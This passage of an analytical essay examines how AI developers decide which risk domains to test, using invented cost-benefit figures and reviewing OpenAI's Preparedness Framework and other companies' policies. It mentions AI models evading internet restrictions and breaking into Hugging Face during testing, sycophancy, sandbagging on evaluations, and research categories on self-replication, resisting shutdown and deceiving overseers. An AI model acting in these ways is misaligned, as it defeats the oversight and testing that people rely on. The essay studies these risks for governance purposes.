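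Containment can also make a test less informative, because testers who cut a model off from the internet don't learn what it would do with a connection. Monitoring interferes less, provided someone can stop the run in time. Hiring outside testers complicates containment because the developer then depends on each firm's setup. Meta attributed its incident to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a security start-up.

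None of this is a good reason to test less. Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, management scholars at McGill University, point out in Down To Earth that most of the summer's incidents came to light during evaluations. If the developers hadn't run these tests, their staff and customers would have received the same models, and everyone would have known less about them.

### What failures can teach

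Failures like these attract attention because something went wrong, which makes them a biased sample. Imagine a developer that leaves 50 possible dangers off its list, three of which later cause harm. Anyone who studies only those three will conclude that omissions are expensive. But the developer couldn't have known in advance which three to test for. At $1.75 million each, testing for all 50 would have cost $87.5 million in the first year. Even if the tests had prevented all the harm, each of the three failures would have to cost more than $29 million on average to justify them. (All these numbers are invented.)

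The real developers had warnings. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update and had seen a model get around its internet restrictions weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. X had described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" in one of its reports. The cases are therefore good evidence for acting on dangers that people inside a company have already noticed, but much weaker evidence for adding speculative risks to an assessment.

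These cases are also weak evidence about catastrophes that have never happened. OpenAI could withdraw its update in a day and X could switch off a feature, though neither step undid the harm already done. Nobody could do the same with a released virus. Even long experience is a poor guide to such events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and good testing would halve that. The chance of ten years without one is 90% without the tests and 95% with them, so getting through a decade safely would be almost no evidence that the tests worked. Developers therefore have to use threat models and expert judgement to justify tests for the most severe dangers.

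Blanchette and Vaast warn that organisations come to treat warnings that did no damage as proof that a risk is tolerable, and someone could easily read the summer's break-ins that way. They also note that fixing the last failure doesn't show where the next gap will appear. OpenAI concedes that future incidents may not resemble this one.

A developer can list a risk and still assess it badly. X included child sexual abuse material in its reports, but it classified the spread of such images as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle attributes this to a narrow view of child protection that focused on users' ages and minors' access to the platform. OpenAI had cybersecurity on its list throughout, yet its models broke into Hugging Face while it was testing for that risk. Only the GPT-4o update is a clear example of harm from a risk that was missing from the release tests.

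A fairer record would include the dangers that tests caught before release, as well as false alarms such as the one that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's review of its test runs is more useful than most incident reports because it gives the total number of runs along with the break-ins. Developers have little incentive to publish this kind of information, and Google said nothing about its own incident for four months, which suggests that outsiders see only part of it.

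## A worked model for deciding whether to add a risk

A developer that considers adding a risk domain has to set a fairly predictable cost against an uncertain benefit. The formula below does this for one domain and one model. It gives the net value of testing for the danger, compared with releasing the model without looking for it:

V = p·s·(m·L − G) − (1 − p)·a·G − C

The hypothetical developer could fill it in for its manipulation test as follows. The numbers in this and later examples are invented unless attributed to a named source.

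| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger is present | 2% |
| s | Chance that the test detects a danger that is present | 80% |
| m | Share of the loss that safeguards avert | 70% |
| L | Expected loss if the danger is present and the developer releases the model without safeguards | $5 billion |
| G | Cost of the safeguards and the delay they cause | $120 million |
| a | Chance of a false alarm when the danger is absent | 5% |
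| C | Cost of the test and the time it takes | $13 million |

The first term covers a real danger that the test finds. The developer then spends $120 million on safeguards that avert $3.5 billion of harm, a net gain of $3.38 billion. This happens in 1.6% of cases (80% of 2%), so it is worth about $54 million averaged over all cases. The second term covers false alarms, in which the developer spends $120 million on safeguards it doesn't need. Averaged over all cases, false alarms cost about $6 million. The test costs $13 million whatever it finds. There is no term for missed dangers, because the developer would have released the model without the test anyway.

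Adding the manipulation test is therefore worth about $35 million. If everything except p is held fixed, the formula reduces to V = 2,710p − 19, in millions of dollars. V is zero when p is 0.7%, so the test pays if the chance that the model is dangerous in this way is at least 1 in 143.

### What the company gains and what society gains

That calculation includes harm to everyone. If the model helps someone manipulate an election, the company may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but voters and candidates bear most of the damage. Suppose the company bears a tenth of L, or $500 million. Finding a real danger then saves it only $230 million after paying for safeguards, so the average benefit to the company of running the test is less than $4 million. The company loses about $15 million on average by running the test, and it breaks even only when p reaches 10%.

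| Chance that the danger is present | Net value to society | Net value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$16 million | −$19 million |
| 0.7% | $0 | −$18 million |
| 2% | $35 million | −$15 million |
| 4% | $89 million | −$11 million |
| 10% | $252 million | $0 |

Between 0.7% and 10%, the test is good for society but bad for the company. This gap is the model's main result. It arises even if the company is careful and well informed, because both columns use the same test and probabilities and differ only in whose losses they count.

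If a government paid the whole $13 million for the test, the company would still lose about $2 million on average, because it would expect to spend more on false alarms than it saved by catching real dangers. At p = 2%, the test would be worthwhile for the company only if it bore about 37% of the harm, or if the test became both cheaper and more accurate.

G may also differ for the company and society, since a sale lost to a competitor costs the company more than it costs society. If half of the $120 million were sales that moved to competitors, society's cost would be $60 million and its gain from the test would rise to about $39 million, while the company's calculation would stay the same.

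The share of the harm that a company bears is a guess, and it probably differs between domains. A company would bear a much larger share of the harm from a cyberattack on its own customers than from a slow loss of trust in elections. It may also care about harm to strangers even when that harm doesn't affect the company, which would bring its calculation closer to society's.

### False alarms across many domains

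False alarms, which lead a developer to respond to dangers that aren't there, become more likely as it assesses more domains. If each domain's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, at least one false alarm would occur in 14% of releases of harmless models with three domains, 34% with eight and 54% with fifteen.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. The same team may set every threshold too low, or use the same unrealistically powerful setup in every test, so that several false alarms occur together. In the extreme case, all fifteen tests always err together, so only 5% of releases have a false alarm, but each of those has fifteen. In a middle case, a shared fault sets off every alarm in 3% of releases, and the remaining errors are independent. Each test's false alarm rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the fifteen domains falls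 from 54% to 29%.

The average number of false alarms is 0.75 per release in all three cases, regardless of correlation. Correlation affects their average cost only if the responses overlap. If every alarm requires its own $120 million response, false alarms across fifteen domains cost an average of $90 million however the errors are related. If one delay and one set of safeguards can deal with any number of alarms, the average is $64 million with independent errors and $6 million with perfectly correlated ones.

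Missed dangers can be correlated too. A model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test may hide its abilities in every domain at once. Adding domains then gives the developer much less protection than it would if the misses were independent.

A developer could reduce false alarms by acting only when a second test confirms the first. If the second test has the same cost and error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and only 4% of releases with fifteen domains have a false alarm. But the developer now acts on only 64% of real dangers instead of 80%. In the manipulation example, this lowers the value to society from $35 million to $29 million, while the company's loss shrinks from $15 million to $11 million. A company that bears little of the harm therefore has a reason to demand more proof before acting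 than society would want.

### Two large dangers and ten small ones

The model so far assumes that the developer can pay for any test worth its cost, but in practice its testing budget is limited, so money for a new domain comes out of the others. Suppose that spending x million dollars on a domain detects a danger there with probability 1 − exp(−x). The first million then gives a 63% chance of detection, and each further million cuts the remaining chance of missing the danger by 63%. Suppose also that two large domains each account for 45% of the total expected loss, and ten small ones account for 1% each.

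If a developer with $6 million tests only the two large domains, it spends $3 million on each, detects dangers there 95% of the time, and covers 86% of the expected loss. If it divides the money evenly among all twelve domains, it spends $500,000 on each and detects dangers 39% of the time, so it covers only 39% of the expected loss, less than half as much.

The small domains become worth testing once the developer has spent enough on the large ones. The return on the next dollar in a large domain is proportional to 45·exp(−x), while the first dollar in a small domain has a return of 1 on the same scale. The two are equal when x is the natural logarithm of 45, about 3.8, so the developer should spend nothing on the small domains until the budget passes about $7.6 million. After that, the developer should divide each extra dollar equally among all twelve domains.

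| Budget | Two large domains only | Even split over twelve | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 86% | 39% | 86% |
| $12 million | 90% | 63% | 92% |
| $24 million | 90% | 86% | 97% |

This is a standard problem in search theory, which the US Navy developed during the Second World War to find hostile submarines. Liang Hong's *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) works through the case of two places to search, using the same detection formula. All the effort goes to the more likely place until the budget passes a threshold that depends on the odds between the two, after which the second place also gets a share. An earlier paper, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), gives the general rule that effort goes wherever the rate of return is highest at that moment.

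The rule can favour a smaller danger over a larger one if the smaller one is cheaper to test for. If an automated question set made one of the small domains ten times as easy to test, the first dollar spent on it would have a return of 10 instead of 1, and it would be worth funding once the budget passed about $3 million. This is a good reason to run cheap screening tests in many domains, even when in-depth tests cover only a few. A large fixed cost, such as half a million dollars to create a test before it can detect anything, raises the budget at which a small domain is worth testing.

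The best plan also depends on beliefs that may be wrong. In one of Hong's examples, a searcher thinks the target is twice as likely to be in the first of two locations as in the second. With two units of effort, the best plan given those beliefs seems to offer a 65% chance of success, against 63% for a plan that puts more effort into the first location. But if the target is in the first location, the second plan is better, with an 82% chance of success against 74%. Hong shows that nobody can construct a plan that maximises the true chance of detection, since that would require knowing where the target is.

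The choice is even harder when experts disagree. The usual method is to average their probabilities and make one plan from the average. Hong gives a case in which making a separate plan from each set of probabilities and then averaging the plans has a better true chance of success than the usual method. A developer that gets conflicting estimates from two groups of experts could try both methods and see whether they lead to different tests.

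Concentrating on the two large domains can still be the better plan when the developer's estimates are quite wrong. With a $6 million budget, it covers more of the expected loss than an even split unless the ten small domains together carry more than 59% of the loss, compared with the developer's estimate of 10%. But it gives no protection against a danger in those ten domains. Hong proves that a long enough search by the best plan almost certainly finds the target even if the searcher's probabilities were poor, as long as the searcher didn't rule out the true location altogether. If a danger is missing from the developer's list, the developer has in effect ruled out its location, and a bigger budget for the existing domains won't find it.

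Money for testing can also be spent on oversight, which may help with dangers that nobody thought to list. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) compares the two for Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars when its automated system malfunctioned. Using a potential loss of $500 million, the paper estimates that better testing would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million by making a fault less likely. Emergency shutdown switches and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced it to about $74 million by making a fault less likely to cause harm. Both estimates rely on probabilities assumed in hindsight, so the ranking means little, but the example does show that oversight can greatly reduce losses without anyone identifying the fault in advance.

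### When the numbers are guesses

The formula needs values for p and L, which nobody has for a new danger. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this problem is worse for frontier AI than for most technologies, because people can't list all the relevant harmful events, let alone say how likely they are. The paper proposes systematically constructing hypothetical disasters to make the list longer, but a developer would still have to estimate the probability of each one.

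One response is to check how the decision changes across the range of plausible values. Suppose experts put p between 0.2% and 5%, and L between $1 billion and $20 billion. The manipulation test loses society $18 million if both are at their lowest and gains it $537 million if both are at their highest. The test is then a reasonable bet for society, even though the experts haven't agreed on a probability.

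The range for L should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds to what other models already make possible. If competitors' models would cause 80% of the harm anyway, L falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, and the test loses society $10 million instead of gaining $35 million. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies may behave recklessly partly because each expects its competitors to. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a baseline that moves with each new model can hide a steady rise in total risk.

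Catastrophic losses cause a different problem. If a danger's worst outcome is a $100 trillion loss, the test breaks even for society at a probability of about 1 in 3 million. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 1 in 3 million or 1 in 3 billion, so the formula justifies testing for almost any disaster someone can describe. Even doubling the cost of the test or the rate of false alarms makes no practical difference to the answer.

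The gap between the company and society also widens, because a company can't lose more than it has. If the company is worth $500 billion, it bears at most 0.5% of a $100 trillion loss. Its break-even probability is about 1 in 15,000, roughly 200 times society's.

Leaving catastrophes out would not be neutral either. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that ignoring or marginalising them can seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis, even though their probability is often impossible to quantify. A developer that enters zero because it has no estimate is still using an estimate, which is probably a bad one.

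Judging catastrophes one at a time can also go wrong. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers two disasters that will each halve people's future consumption unless society prevents them. Under its assumptions, society would give up as much as 40% of its present and future consumption to prevent one of them. Preventing each costs 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society does best by preventing exactly one, because after paying for the first, people have less left to spend and a second sacrifice hurts them more.

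A $13 million test is far too small to have this effect on the economy, and Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary rule works for a few small projects. Their result matters more for responses such as a long halt to AI development, or for a company whose safeguards against several dangers together take up much of its budget. They also find that preventing one catastrophe is more valuable when others are possible, and that it may help prevent a related one. Either effect could justify a test that would not seem worthwhile if its danger were considered alone.

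### What a first look is worth

When p is unknown, a developer can pay for a small study before deciding on the full test. Suppose it thinks there is a 1-in-20 chance that manipulation is a serious danger and p is 10%, and that otherwise p is 0.1%. The average is about 0.6%, just below the break-even point, so the full test would cost society a net $3 million or so and the developer should reject it.

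Now suppose a $1 million first look, perhaps a few weeks of threat modelling and a short question set, can show whether the danger is serious. The developer then runs the full test only if it is, in which case the test is worth $252 million to society. The first look has an expected value of about $12 million net of its cost, even though the full test wasn't worth running without it. A real first look would be less conclusive and so worth less, but it could be wrong fairly often and still be worth more than it costs.

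The same first look is worth nothing to the company that bears a tenth of the harm. Even if the danger turns out to be serious, the company only breaks even on the full test, so it would pay $1 million for information it couldn't profit from. The gap between private and social value therefore affects whether anyone investigates a new danger at all.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss when someone makes the best use of a signal. It distinguishes a signal's value on its own from its value to someone who already has other information. So a new cybersecurity test may be excellent and still add little if an existing test would have led the developer to the same decision.

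This also sets an upper limit on when testing makes sense. In the manipulation example, once p passes 12.8%, society does better if the developer installs the safeguards without testing, because the expected harm from dangers the test would miss exceeds the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Below 0.7%, society does better if the developer releases the model without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between those values, where the result can change what the developer does at an acceptable cost.

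A result that nobody acts on has no value, however accurate it is. In the example, the test's benefits to society cover its $13 million cost only if the developer acts on at least 27% of its alarms. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore advises specifying which decision depends on an evaluation before building it.

Evidence from one company suggests that fixing problems can be harder than finding them. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), evaluations of a deployed system produced new findings every two weeks, but the company changed the system only three times. Critical failures rose for six weeks after an April release, then fell. The paper suggests that the company lacked repairs more than information, though it notes that saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same pattern. If repairs are the bottleneck at an AI developer, the next million dollars may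 be better spent fixing known problems than testing for another danger.

### Cost-benefit reasoning or fixed limits

The formula is a form of cost-benefit analysis. The best argument for it is that it counts the downsides of caution, such as delayed benefits and diverted staff, which a rule based only on the risks of release leaves out. It also makes people state their assumptions, so that someone who disagrees can point to a particular number. Writing down separate calculations for the company and for society makes the gap between them easier to see and possible to measure.

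Break-even analysis can work even without a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes using it when people know the range of possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead. Similarly, experts who can't agree on p may all agree that it is above 0.7%, which is enough to justify the manipulation test.

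Break-even analysis fails when the range of possible harms is too wide. Sunstein gives the example of a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, to which no one can assign probabilities. He argues that treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because nobody has a reason to think they are. Ziosi and colleagues go further and call cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments". They add that it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly, and both are central to frontier AI.

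Other safety-critical industries often use fixed limits instead. According to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that prevents an American aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two limits like these, many industries require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

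A developer can use a fixed limit to decide whether the risk left after testing is low enough to release the model. The formula only shows whether testing is better than not testing. In the manipulation example, the expected loss is $100 million before testing. The test and the safeguards avert $56 million of it, which makes the test worthwhile, but $44 million remains. With a limit of $20 million, the developer would have to find better safeguards or hold the model back, however much the test's benefits exceeded its cost.

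Limits are also useful when a company judges its own risks. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. And because the limit is on harm to society, it applies however little of that harm the company would bear. If society applied the "grossly disproportionate" rule to the manipulation test and counted each dollar of averted harm as three, the test would be required at any p above 0.23%, regardless of the company's break-even point of 10%.

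Risk limits also require risk estimates, which is their weakness. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates for AI too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can measure more easily. Setting limits also requires value judgements. Regulators' limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

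A developer that sets a separate limit for each domain also has to tighten those limits as it adds domains. If it accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster in each, the total is about 0.3% with three domains and 1.5% with fifteen. Keeping the total at 0.3% would require limits five times as strict. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit roughly equal to their sum. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly judge each risk individually in their frameworks, and often don't explain how to judge the total.

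A precautionary approach does not use probabilities. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* describes the rule as particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense when people can't assign probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

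Sunstein's main objection is that avoiding one worst case can be very costly, create other dangers, or mean giving up enormous benefits. This objection is strong against refusing to release a model that might cure diseases, but much weaker against testing the model, which costs $13 million and takes some time. Rawls's second condition nearly holds for a test, since the developer gives up little by running it. Precaution is therefore easier to justify when it means looking for a catastrophic danger than when it means banning the technology that might cause it.

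The same distinction weakens the case for waiting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" and would postpone it until regulators know more. But regulators will learn more only if someone investigates, so his argument supports an initial investigation even if it also supports delaying binding rules.

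The two approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can support precaution when AI is closely connected to other systems and one failure can set off others. In the formula, such connections raise L. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes a middle course in international law, where the 1992 Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Governments choose the goal first, then look for the cheapest way to reach it, without having to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

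A developer could use the same method for its list of risks. In the example with twelve domains, suppose it decides that its tests must cover 90% of the expected loss. The best split of the money achieves this for $9.8 million, while an even split needs $27.6 million. The developer still has to estimate how the expected loss divides among the domains. It can't rely on precaution instead, because all twelve may have an unacceptable worst case. If its budget allows it to study only two in depth, it has to compare the twelve by likelihood and harm, even with rough numbers.

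## How developers choose which risks to test and how deeply

AI developers use written criteria and expert judgement, not formulas like the ones above, to choose which risks to test for. OpenAI explains its choices in unusual detail in its Preparedness Framework.

The newest version dates from April 2025, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Constantin reported that the 2025 version no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described a plan to "evolve" it, which sounds like a smaller change. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 version. At the end of that month the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, and the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include one. The 2025 version is therefore the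 one to use, though OpenAI may already do more than it requires.

### The five criteria

OpenAI uses the term Tracked Category for a danger that it measures in every covered release. A danger has to meet all five of these criteria to become one:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
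- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same harm on that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools like those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

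This bar applies to the harm that a threat model describes, not to its expected loss. A danger certain to cost $5 billion has the same expected loss as one with a 1-in-40 chance of costing $200 billion, but only the second reaches the bar. In the worked example, testing for manipulation was worth $35 million to society when the expected loss was $5 billion. Under OpenAI's rule, the hypothetical developer would not run that test unless someone could describe how manipulation might cause about $200 billion in damage.

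The plausibility and measurability criteria mostly limit cost, because companies using them avoid paying to investigate dangers that nobody can describe or to run tests that nobody can interpret. The severity and irremediability criteria focus effort on the losses that are largest and hardest to undo. The net-new criterion partly serves both purposes, since restricting a model prevents little harm if people can already do the same thing without it.

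Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, a danger still counts as net new after other companies release models that pose it. This avoids the problem Ziosi and colleagues described, in which a moving baseline hides a steady rise in total risk.

The last criterion excludes slow-building harms that people could repair. The flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, would probably not have met it. Slow harms can still be very large, and people may not notice them until they have become hard to repair.

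OpenAI's requirement that a danger meet all five criteria also gives different results from weighing costs against benefits. In the worked example, a large enough loss could justify a fairly unreliable test, but under OpenAI's rule, a danger that fails one criterion doesn't qualify, however strongly it meets the other four.

### Dangers that nobody can test for yet

A danger can be unmeasurable simply because nobody has built a test for it. OpenAI has specialist-written questions on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. It also tests whether a model can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. The hypothetical developer has no comparable test for manipulation and won't until it pays the fixed cost of adding that domain. If it pays that cost only for dangers it can already measure, it will never build a manipulation test.

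OpenAI's answer to this problem is a separate list of Research Categories. These are dangers that don't meet all the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The 2025 list has five:

| Research category | What it covers | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked domain |
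| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real conditions | Find a way round it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources | Move it to the tracked list |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging protections | Show that the safeguards withstand it if the model is High or Critical in a tracked domain |
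| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity threshold, but OpenAI moved them to the research list because nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, that make the harm less likely regardless of what a model can explain. The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do.

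A research category requires much less work than a tracked one. OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, investing in tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It doesn't commit to measuring the danger in every release or to finishing a test by a set date, so a danger could stay on the research list indefinitely. The Safety Advisory Group, the committee that advises on releases, receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes.

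OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though its harm would be indirect. The company is concerned that faster research could create new dangers more quickly than its staff can find and control them. Self-improvement was part of a broader category called model autonomy in 2023, and OpenAI made it a separate tracked category in 2025. OpenAI rates a model High in this category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

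### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published as a beta version in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and CBRN weapons. A model would have been rated Critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024 and rated it borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories.

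In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which set a high bar for severe harm, and that many of these risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it was contributing to such solutions, for example by working on an industry standard for showing where online content comes from and by supporting state laws on the same subject.

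In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would continue to address persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Unlike a tracked category, none of these measures includes a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model.

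Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be "shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk. OpenAI described the change in similar terms, but critics saw the removal of persuasion as a loss. Measuring a risk before release can still be worthwhile when the risk needs a response from society. Election officials, for instance, could prepare better if they knew how persuasive the next model was.

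OpenAI's stated reason also explains only part of its decision to leave persuasion off both lists. Failing the five criteria keeps a risk off the tracked list but not the research list, since every research category fails them too. To justify leaving persuasion off the research list as well, OpenAI would have to show that it has little potential even to contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI doesn't make that case in its published explanation.

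By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It was concerned that someone could misuse a very persuasive model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back into its risk documents, though not into the Preparedness Framework. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The threshold for harm is much lower than in the Preparedness Framework, since the document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but it gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

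OpenAI also argues there that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. This argument is reasonable for organised campaigns, which show up in patterns across many accounts, but weaker for persuasion inside a long private conversation with one user. Monitoring also works only once people are using the model, so some may already have been manipulated by the time anyone notices.

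### Does newer evidence meet the criteria?

The case for tracking persuasion became stronger in June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

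These results are most relevant to whether the danger can be measured. Donations are a better measure than questionnaires because people give up something they value. But OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and persuading someone to give to charity is quite different from persuading them to riot or accept a stolen election. A developer would have to show that a model's ability to win donations also lets it persuade people to do these more harmful things.

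The findings also support the claim that the danger is net new. A political campaign could always hire skilled canvassers, but not thousands of them for the price of running a model. OpenAI's criterion covers new scale and lower cost as well as wholly new kinds of harm, so a model could meet it without outperforming the experts.

Severity is much harder to establish. The experiments did not involve anything near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and ethically could not have. Someone would need to write a threat model showing how persuasion could lead to harm on that scale, perhaps through mass violence or a war that a manipulated electorate supported. Such a path is plausible but has many steps, and other people could interrupt it at most of them. The path from self-improvement to severe harm is also indirect, so OpenAI can't consistently reject persuasion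 just because its path is indirect.

There is little evidence on the last criterion. An election result is hard to reverse, while a false belief can often be corrected, so whether a risk meets the criterion depends on the threat model.

Persuasion therefore probably still falls short of OpenAI's standard for a tracked category, mainly because its potential harms are not severe enough. But the evidence makes it hard to justify leaving persuasion off the research list, which is for dangers with incomplete threat models.

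### Five developers' lists

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework serve the same purpose as the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | Domains | Stated reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Danger must meet all five criteria |
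| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research and development; sabotage by the model | Policy covers catastrophic risks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; automation of AI research; misalignment | Policy covers the main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable |
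| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Policy covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control |

OpenAI drew on Meta's criteria when it wrote its own, and the main difference is that OpenAI added "measurable". Although Meta's criteria are slightly easier to meet, its 2025 list leaves out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks. Applying the criteria evidently takes a lot of judgement, so two careful companies could use the same ones and arrive at different lists.

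A company may also act on dangers outside its formal list. Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but the company kept Claude Mythos from general release mainly because of the model's cyber abilities.

None of the reasons in the table is a cost-benefit test. OpenAI's criteria don't include the price of a test, the cost of safeguards or the benefits that a delay would postpone. The closest provision in the framework is an instruction to the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which applies to how OpenAI responds to a danger, not to which dangers it looks for. Leaving cost out makes it harder for managers to drop a severe danger just because testing for it is expensive. But cost can still influence whether they judge a danger plausible or measurable, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

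### Screening every model, studying a few in depth

The resources a developer needs for testing depend on which domains it chooses and how thoroughly it tests each model in each one. OpenAI calls its screening tests Scalable Evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI has decided in advance will count as a sign of danger. The company says it needs tests that scale because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

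The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for an in-depth test that OpenAI calls a Deep Dive. OpenAI also runs Deep Dives periodically to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer assesses ten models a year, and that screening costs $50,000 per model and in-depth testing costs $1 million per model. Testing all ten in depth would cost $10 million. Screening all ten and then testing in depth only the two that look worrying would cost $2.5 million.

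Screening first saves money but reduces the chance of finding a danger, because both tests now have to flag a dangerous model. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they catch 81%. The developer can recover most of the difference by lowering the score that triggers closer study. If screening then catches 98% of dangerous models and sends four of the ten models on for closer study, the two tests together catch 88%, at a cost of $4.5 million.

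The errors in a real programme probably aren't independent. A model that hides its abilities could do so in both tests, and an automated test could miss a class of danger that its designers never considered. OpenAI's approach to biological and chemical threats has a weakness of this kind. It prioritises biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results to indicate the level for chemical weapons too. This avoids a second set of tests, but it would fail for a model that was unusually good at chemistry and only ordinary at biology.

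The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group decide when to ask for in-depth tests, and commits the company to outside evaluation only when it is "available and feasible". Under pressure to meet a release date, the group could read an ambiguous screening result as reassuring. A rule requiring in-depth tests above a certain screening score would reduce this risk, though the company would sometimes have to pay for tests that the group could see were unnecessary.

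### Exempting small updates and reusing old results

A developer that releases many versions of a model can save money by not assessing each one from scratch. OpenAI's framework applies to a release only if the release could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High capability threshold, fine-tuned, distilled (smaller, trained to imitate the original) or compressed versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that a version has become significantly more capable.

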